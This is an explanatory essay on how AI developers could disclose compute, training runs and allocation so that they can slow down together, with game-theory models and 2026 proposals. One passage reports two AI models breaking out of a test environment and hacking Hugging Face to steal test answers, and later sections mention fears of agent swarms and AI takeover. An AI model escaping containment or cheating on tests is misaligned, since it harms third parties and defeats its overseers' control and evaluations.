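# Mutual Disclosure Among AI Developers as a Condition for Slowing Down Together

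## Why developers who want to slow down ask to see each other's figures

Under mutual disclosure, each AI developer reveals agreed facts about its work on condition that the others do the same. These facts could include how many chips it runs, how large its current training run is, or how its unreleased models score on tests. Developers could disclose them to each other, an outside auditor, a government or the public.

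Most of the proposals date from 2026 and respond to the same problem. Senior people at several frontier developers (companies training AI models that are among the most capable in existence) have come to think that AI may soon improve faster than they can make it safe. They would like more time, but they think a company that slows down alone will lose ground to those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, since everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but each company fears what it would lose by going first. A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know whether they have, and at present it mostly can't find out.

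### Making a frontier model, mostly out of sight

Developers build frontier models using specialised chips that they own or rent, in numbers large enough to fill whole data centres. The processing these chips supply is called compute. Engineers measure it in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour).

Pretraining uses the first large block of compute. The model, a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights, predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The resulting model has learned a great deal but doesn't reliably do what people ask. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts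 more likely.

Then the company's own staff start using the model, often well before any customer does. This stage matters a great deal for a slowdown because staff use the model, among other things, to build the next one. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay reports that, as of May, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase. In a March poll, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. (Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.) The poll took place before the company revealed Mythos to the public on April 7. Carried far enough, this trend leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people.

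A rival can test the models a company sells and observe its data centres from the ground or by satellite. But the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next, so observing the building reveals little about the work inside. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Public test scores don't help much either, because they measure the models' performance, not how much the models are speeding up work at the laboratory that made them.

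An accident in July 2026 showed that a competitor who judges a developer by its product launches can miss its more capable models. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

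### Pause, slowdown, cap

People who want AI to develop less quickly ask for different things, and the differences decide which figures anyone would need to see.

A pause stops a defined kind of work for a time, such as all training of models above a certain size. Checking a pause means finding out whether anyone is running a forbidden job. A slowdown lets the work continue but makes it take longer, for example by extending testing or starting the next training run later. This is harder to check, because recognizing a delay requires knowing the original schedule. A cap on the rate of progress limits how much more capable models may become in a given period and lets each company decide how to stay under the limit. Checking a cap requires a measure of capability that all the participants accept, and they would have to apply it to models that nobody outside the company that built them has used.

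Most of the 2026 proposals prefer the term "pacing," which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability, without necessarily halting work. The term's breadth has helped the proposals gather signatures.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essays

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute later clarified that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already in use, and that the request concerned only the very few developers able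 to train at that scale. The signatories did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. They did quote OpenAI's recent remark that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to cap the growth rate of compute used for new models.

No laboratory observed the pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so there was little to learn from studying them for longer. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He may be right about safety research, but companies could also have used the time to work out how to check on one another. Anthropic now gives the lack of any such method as the obstacle.

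The argument took a new form once AI began to do AI research. In December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). On June 4, 2026, Favaro and Clark went further and called for systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and that no one was secretly using the lull to get ahead. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. They stopped short of a promise, but Axios counted Anthropic as the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

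The essay also set out what a meaningful slowdown or pause would take:

- Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier take part, and they are in more than one country.
- All of them stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The terms settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

These terms are hard to meet. An agreement among American companies alone would fail the first, however candid the companies were. On the third, Favaro and Clark note that detecting cheating is a lower standard than verification, which requires satisfying everyone that nobody is cheating, and that even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. They add that anyone who quietly continues while the rest pause could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification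 regimes are possible, but concede that such regimes took decades to build, and they do not think the world has that long.

Employees of frontier AI companies then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement dated July 2026. An early version carried 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research.

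They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, with a third party's support when the moment comes. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this restraint made the statement possible, because people could sign it without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether it is time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI will probably be catastrophic, found the statement mealy-mouthed for much the same reason.

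Two signatories came close to explicitly asking for disclosure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more transparency inside the United States about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, though he added that transparency alone would not settle an international race. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

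In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan for pacing AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Under his plan, each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, which Amodei called the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

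The plan requires less at the outset than the June conditions did. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei allowed that the steps need not come strictly in order. He uses "pacing" in his title to mean that companies take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them (prevent misuse), and that third parties confirm this. He does not mean halting training or technical progress.

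His rivals answered within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI and had signed the 2023 letter, wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Neither man named a rate of progress he would accept. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed President Trump's opposition to slowing down among the obstacles, along with domestic and foreign competition and the profit motive.

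Amodei's sequel appeared on November 30. Pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is a cooler view of pauses than his company had taken in June. What he now wanted was legislation, on five principles that Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and they disclose serious incidents. Sensitive details go to independent evaluators or regulators.
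2. Government agencies, or testers whom they license, examine every frontier model. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. One version is a waiting period in which a much more capable new model may not help to improve future ones.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

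The first, second and fourth extend to the stage when a developer is using a model but not selling it, which rivals cannot observe.

Anthropic also took two small steps alone. It adopted an experimental 14-day wait before any model that advances the frontier may work on making later models more capable, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had paused its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in. Two companies have therefore slowed down briefly on their own, so the claim that no company can do so is too strong. But in September Amodei had spoken of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability,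 and no developer has offered to delay for close to that long by itself.

### Whether the leaders should set the pace

Anthropic was ahead when it began asking for coordination. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the week before and had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion. Anthropic staff accounted for just under half of the early signatures on the July statement.

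Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company would revise them as soon as they got in its way. He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks he isn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf thinks bank supervision works because the state requires it and can punish banks. In his view, outside evaluators that a company admits voluntarily would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

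Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued that the frontier would stay where it is if the laboratory with the top model agreed not to use it for frontier research but let everyone else do so. Howard does not want AI slowed himself; he was challenging the consistency of those who do. Favaro and Clark had already given Anthropic's answer to such proposals, which is that a pause by one company changes who leads and accomplishes much less than a joint pause. Howard's rule has the same weakness, because a rival with access to the best model could surpass it and move the frontier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small concession to his argument.

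The proposers reply to Karpf that they are asking for law. In September, Amodei had already called on governments to require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, so the charge that he wants the industry to regulate itself was never quite fair. By November he was writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one defecting company could put the public at risk. He also wrote that individual states should be free in most areas to go further than any federal statute, and admitted that a company that leads in order to set a good example also speeds up the field.

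Karpf's objection still holds on the question of who gains. A limit that binds all developers equally tends to keep them in the order they were in when it took effect. Amodei presented this as a benefit, since developers would get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in third place may reasonably want to see the leader's figures before it agrees. It would want to know how far ahead the leader's unreleased models are and, in the case of Anthropic's six-week delay, whether the training run had really been due to start in November.

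## Deciding whether disclosure would be enough to make slowing rational

A company in third place might ask for the leader's figures because it is ready to slow down and wants to be sure that the leader is slowing too, or because it is trying to catch up and wants to see how far behind it is. Disclosure can persuade the company to slow only in the first case.

Two simple games show the difference precisely. In each, two developers choose whether to slow or race, and the table gives the payoffs to one of them. The numbers are invented and represent how good that developer thinks each outcome is, taking both profit and safety into account.

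| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 10 | 0 |
| Developer races | 8 in the assurance game, 12 in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 |

### When doubt about the rival is the only obstacle

In the assurance game, a developer does best when both slow and worst when it slows alone. Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival slows. Slowing is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Slowing is at least as good as racing when 6p ≥ 4, so the developer slows only if it puts the chance at two thirds or more.

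Suppose a developer starts from even odds that its rival will slow, then receives a report that the rival has slowed from a system that is right 90% of the time. In 100 such cases, the rival slows in 50, and the system correctly reports 45 of them. The rival races in the other 50, and the system wrongly reports slowing in 5. So 45 of the 50 reports of slowing are true, the developer's estimate that the rival has slowed rises to 90%, and slowing is now worth 9, compared with 7.6 for racing. A system that is right only 60% of the time raises the estimate to 60%, at which racing is still worth more, at 6.4 compared with 6 for slowing.

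A suspicious developer needs better evidence. If it starts from one chance in ten, the 90% system brings it only to even odds, and changing its mind would take a system that is right about 95% of the time. The rival is making the same calculation, so each developer's reports have to convince the other.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out the general version while all three were at OpenAI. They treat AI safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not doing so. Cooperating, for them, means spending enough on safety, which may cost speed. They list five things that make it more likely:

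- more confidence that others will cooperate
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates

Disclosure mainly affects a developer's confidence that its rival is slowing. It can also reduce the loss from slowing alone, because a developer that soon learns its rival is racing can quickly resume racing itself. If that raised the payoff from slowing alone from 0 to 2, a developer that thought its rival equally likely to slow or race would slow even without a favourable report.

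Askell and colleagues add that trust and distrust are both self-reinforcing. They also concede that their analysis assumes that cooperation is all or nothing and that each company perfectly understands what the other is doing. But companies can slow down to different degrees, and two companies could disagree about whether a delayed training run counts as slowing down.

### When a company would race anyway

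Now suppose that a developer gets 12 if it races while its rival slows. If the rival slows with probability p, racing is worth 4 + 8p and slowing is worth 10p. Racing is therefore better by 4 − 2p, which is never less than 2, so slowing is not worthwhile whatever the developer believes about its rival. Even with proof that the rival has slowed, the developer would get 12 by racing and only 10 by slowing.

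The companies' leaders describe an assurance game, although Axios called their position a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the prisoner's dilemma reading, arguing that racing raises the risks, may bring less than its advocates expect and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, some developers have valued the prize at 12 when they should have valued it at 8, and correcting that estimate would do more to make slowing rational than any figures about their rivals.

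Still, a company whose true payoff is 12 has a strong incentive to say it would slow if others did. Rivals can't see its payoffs, so a cautious designer would plan for the prisoner's dilemma.

Slowing can be rational in that game if the choice recurs, the developers can detect cheating, and they respond to it. Suppose each developer slows until it sees the other racing, and then races permanently. The threat is believable because a developer whose rival is racing gets 4 by racing and 0 by slowing. Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next period relative to the present one, and k the number of periods a developer can cheat before the other detects it and responds.

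Slowing for ever is worth 10/(1 − d). Cheating brings 12 for k periods and 4 afterwards, which is worth (12 − 8d^k)/(1 − d). Slowing is at least as good when 10 ≥ 12 − 8d^k, or

d^k ≥ 0.25.

With d = 0.7, the agreement holds at a lag of three periods (0.343) but fails at four (0.240). If a period is a month, quarterly figures would be just frequent enough if they arrived immediately, but half-yearly figures would not.

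The permitted lag is sensitive to the developers' patience and to the payoff from racing alone. At d = 0.9, they can tolerate a lag of 13 periods. But if that payoff were 20, the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.625, and a developer with d = 0.7 would have to expect discovery within a single period.

The weight d also reflects the developer's estimate of the chance that the contest will still be open next period. A company that expects a decisive breakthrough within months has little reason to worry about how rivals will respond next year. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once, where cooperation is harder. In the example, once d falls below 0.25, no report is fast enough to make slowing rational. This is a problem for pacing, because the belief that AI is about to improve very quickly lowers d and is also the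 main reason to want pacing.

### Models in which knowing more makes a race worse

The reports in these games show only whether the rival has slowed. Real figures on compute or test scores would also show how strong the rival is, and in several formal models this knowledge can be dangerous.

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at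 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 56% |
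| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough that the runner-up gains nothing by trying to overtake it, so it cuts more when the race is closer. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the leader cuts some safety in three out of four races. When capabilities are private, weak teams take the large risks, and a weak team wins only if the other team is also weak.

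Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information means more danger, but that is too broad for a decision about disclosure. A developer already knows a good deal about its own models, so the useful comparison is between the bottom two rows, and their order depends on the circumstances. With less enmity and a lower μ, publishing both capabilities makes the race safer. (The lower μ is, the more a team can gain by cutting safety instead of being more capable.)

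The model makes other harsh assumptions. The race happens once, the team with the highest score always wins, and the teams cannot make agreements. They learn one another's capability but never see how much safety a rival has given up. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, which has two states racing for a military technology, a lead only improves the odds. How much it improves them depends on the race's "decisiveness", written m. If a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, the first state's chance of winning is

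e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

At m = 0 each side is equally likely to win the race, whatever its performance, and as m grows the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. In the main illustration, where capability ranges up to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. At m = 6, a team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

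Disclosure makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but it leads them to cut safety to win if they learn they are close. A state gains less by cutting safety when the race is less decisive. Below the level of decisiveness at which the two effects balance, the reduction in competition is the stronger effect.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the space race as an example of openness making a close race worse. The United States entered it in earnest after the public launch of Sputnik. For harmful secrecy, they cite the race for intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

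This example is weaker than it looks. Ignorance may have started the race, but the race continued after the mistake came to light. The American force passed 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the discovery.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the participants are confident of rapid progress and the methods are well established. If Amodei is right that progress is fast and the gaps between the leading American companies are narrow, the frontier AI race is both close and fairly decisive. Publishing everyone's capability is most likely to backfire under those conditions.

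Disclosing a large gap might not calm developers either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in an artificial race, with three levels of private risk, and had them choose between safe and unsafe development. The main result was that falling behind drove players toward unsafe development. Players in a laboratory are not companies, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that a company that learns it is behind will feel less pressure to race.

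The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also neither choose what to disclose nor make agreements, though the parties to any real arrangement would do both. A developer that can choose may disclose for its own advantage. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), which reviews work on patent races, lists signalling strength and persuading cautious competitors to quit among the motives. If the parties can make agreements, however, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information may help each side make its conduct depend on the other's. Their results therefore apply most directly to publishing a ranking of developers with no agreed limit.

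### How fast the news has to travel

A slowdown requires each developer to know whether its rival is still advancing, and two models from 2026 address this need. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each advance their technology until they stop for good. As long as either continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. If the news takes too long on average, the firms can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain. The tolerable delay is longer when the technology is more dangerous and shorter when continuing is more profitable.

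Faster disclosure can also make firms less likely to stop. Suppose each firm fears that its rival may be the kind that never stops. It could stop now and hope that the rival is doing the same, or keep racing until it sees that the rival has stopped. With faster disclosure, a firm loses less by waiting, but neither firm will stop if both wait for the other.

In one of the paper's examples, a firm thinks there is only about one chance in twelve that its rival is reasonable. Stopping together is possible if the average reporting delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time or shorter than about 0.56, but not in between. A modest improvement in reporting could therefore do harm where a large one would help. This result depends on stops being permanent, but a developer that has slowed down can speed up again.

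*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, and pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. Each firm sees the other's internal progress only after a fixed lag, as AI developers do with their rivals' unreleased models. A firm that cheats can use the lag to build a lead that its rival never closes.

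Whether pacing survives depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond the threshold:

- If the danger is low, pacing fails however short the lag.
- If it is intermediate, pacing can hold up to some maximum lag.
- If it is high, pacing can hold at any lag, because neither firm wants to run the risk.

When the danger beyond the threshold is constant, the payoffs in the intermediate case give a condition of the same form as d^k ≥ 0.25, and the chance of disaster is a further reason to discount the future. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten or eliminate the lag.

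In the model, racing together remains an equilibrium whatever the disclosure lag, so quick disclosure makes slowing together possible but does not ensure it. The model's firms also agree on where the safety threshold is, but real developers do not.

### Necessary, sufficient, useless or harmful

Disclosure is enough to make slowing rational when the only obstacle is each developer's doubt that the other will slow too. Both must prefer a joint slowdown to racing alone, and their reports must be accurate enough to give each the confidence it needs to slow. Hassabis and Amodei have said they are in this position, though nobody has tested whether they would act on it.

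Disclosure is necessary but not enough when a secret lead is tempting and the danger is moderate. Disclosure alone doesn't change the payoffs, so the developers also need a response that makes cheating unprofitable. The reports must also arrive before the cheater has gained too much.

Disclosure will not give a developer reason to slow down if it thinks the danger is slight or expects to win before anyone could respond. Disclosure is unnecessary for a developer so afraid of disaster that it would hold back whatever its rivals did. Even one participant that thinks the danger is slight could undo an arrangement that the others would have kept.

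Disclosure is harmful when a race is close and decisive and developers publish their standing without agreeing on a limit, because each learns how little extra risk it would take to get ahead. Reports could avoid some of this harm by showing whether a developer is within an agreed limit rather than how close it is to the next company.

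## Disclosing compute: how much there is and what it is used for

Nobody can train or run a frontier model without chips, and chips need buildings, electricity and contracts that outsiders can check. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" when it published some of its own figures in September 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A developer could disclose its stock of chips, the size and start of each large training run, or how it divides its compute among uses. Only the last of these comes close to showing whether the developer has slowed, and readers would also need to know its total compute.

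### The stock of chips

Outsiders already estimate the stock. The research group Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, which express every chip as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
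| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges are too wide to show which company has the most chips. Google DeepMind could have had more than OpenAI or fewer than Anthropic. Only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over time, which it reported as electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. If Anthropic declared its capacity, the estimate would no longer have to rely on a competitor's guess.

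The participants would first have to agree on what to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of the leading companies' models for their own cloud customers, and including or excluding those chips can change a developer's total by 10 to 25%. Google and Meta also use chips for things like choosing advertisements, and it isn't always clear where that work stops and frontier AI begins.

An agreed compute total would limit what a company could do, but it wouldn't show that the company had slowed down, because the same chips can train models or serve customers.

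### The size and start of a training run

The size of a training run is the number of operations it takes. Developers usually keep this number secret for competitive reasons. Hannah Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that developers could publish it for every model immediately, as a simple first step.

Laws and proposals have used the size of a training run to decide which models deserve attention, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better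 algorithms, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of regulation.

Anthropic called a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to newly cover more of its own models than its rivals' models, because it thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

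A run of 10^26 operations also needs only a small share of a developer's chips. An H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If chips reach 40% of that speed in training, 5% of Anthropic's estimated stock at the end of 2025 could finish the run in 25 days, leaving the other 95% free for other work. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A list of large runs would therefore leave out most of what a laboratory does to improve its models.

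Kaplan's statement worried people who had counted on monitoring large clusters of chips, including backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous forum user, in *backslashN's Shortform*. Some plans for an international agreement would let developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if a small cluster is enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that McCandlish had written only of "most" of the year's Claude models, so Anthropic's largest ones may well have exceeded 10^26. The correction is fair, but a threshold that misses several frontier models is still inadequate.

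The starting date has a different use. If a company files its schedule in advance, its rivals can tell whether a run began late.

### The software overhang

Even a genuine postponement slows AI less than it appears to, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If a company delays a run for six months while its researchers carry on as before, each operation will accomplish about 2.4 times as much (the square root of six) when the run starts. At that rate, Anthropic's six-week delay would have made its next run about 23% more effective.

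In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Eli Lifland (2026) calls the accumulated, unused research progress a "software overhang". Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants frontier companies to begin pacing as soon as possible. He fears that the overhang would cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed, and that before then China could steal the unused methods or they could spread in other ways. He concludes that pacing works much better if it slows research as well as training runs.

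The overhang is probably smaller than the sixfold figure implies. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. Researchers who can't start large runs will have trouble finding out which of their ideas work this way. They also won't have the better model that a large run would have produced to assist them. Still, smaller experiments can continue during a ban on large runs, and a list of starting dates wouldn't reveal them.

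Lifland also claims that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs an account of all a company's compute, even if the rule never mentions compute. One example is Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors. To confirm that a company has kept to it, someone must establish that no internal job is running the new model, that no customer account is doing the research and passing back the results, and that the company isn't using a competitor's model instead. Each check depends on knowing what all the chips are being used for. Lifland is right if the rule's designer expects serious attempts to cheat, but companies that broadly trusted one another could probably manage with a less complete account.

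### Verified compute allocation disclosure, step by step

As a remedy, Lifland proposes verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses and an outside auditor checks the report. A week after his post, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company would produce such a report.

**Logging.** The company keeps a database of every job on its chips and the hours each one used. Each job is classed as research, serving customers, the staff's own use of models, or monitoring. Every entry records the user, the kind of chip and the time. A research entry also includes the code and datasets. An entry for the use of a model includes the model, the amount of text it processed and whether any of this feeds into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer's terms forbid the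 company to keep it. When an AI agent launches an experiment, the log links the experiment to the agent, so a reviewer can trace a job back through the agents that started it.

**Converting chips to a common unit.** An old chip does less computing in an hour than a new one, so the company weights the hours, for instance by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by their rated 8-bit speeds, which makes Amazon's Trainium2 equal to 0.66 of an H100 and Nvidia's GB200 equal to 2.53. Suppose a company does all its research on GB200s and serves customers on Trainium2s, with equal hours on each. Research takes 50% of the raw hours but 79% of the weighted ones. Rated speed only roughly indicates how useful a chip is, and a company could move its capabilities research to chips whose ratios understate their usefulness. Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish the ratios.

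AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capabilities research, which makes models more capable, from all other work. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and staff use of AI for any of these.

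Some of a company's chips are idle because they are spares, are broken, or sit in new racks that nobody has switched on. These chips matter because each use's share is a percentage of all compute, including idle chips. If 7% of the stock is idle, a company that uses 66% of the total for capabilities is using 71% of its running compute for them. If a cap applied to the share of the total, a company could raise its allowance by installing racks early and leaving them switched off.

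**Publishing.** Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. It would give the allocation, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which the company would pick at random, weighted by compute. If one mislabelled project uses a tenth of the compute outside that category, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including it. If it uses a fiftieth, the chance is 45% in one report and 97% over six. A reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

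Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties, beginning with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and moving to financial filings as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they could be liable for them. An auditor would then verify the report. With extra safeguards, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay near 6%.

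Their example shows the same imaginary company before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company would have more to sell while it slowed down. This makes the proposal easier for a company to accept than a pause that leaves its chips idle.

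Larsen and Dean (2026), writing on the AI Futures Project's blog, estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

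### What Anthropic has published

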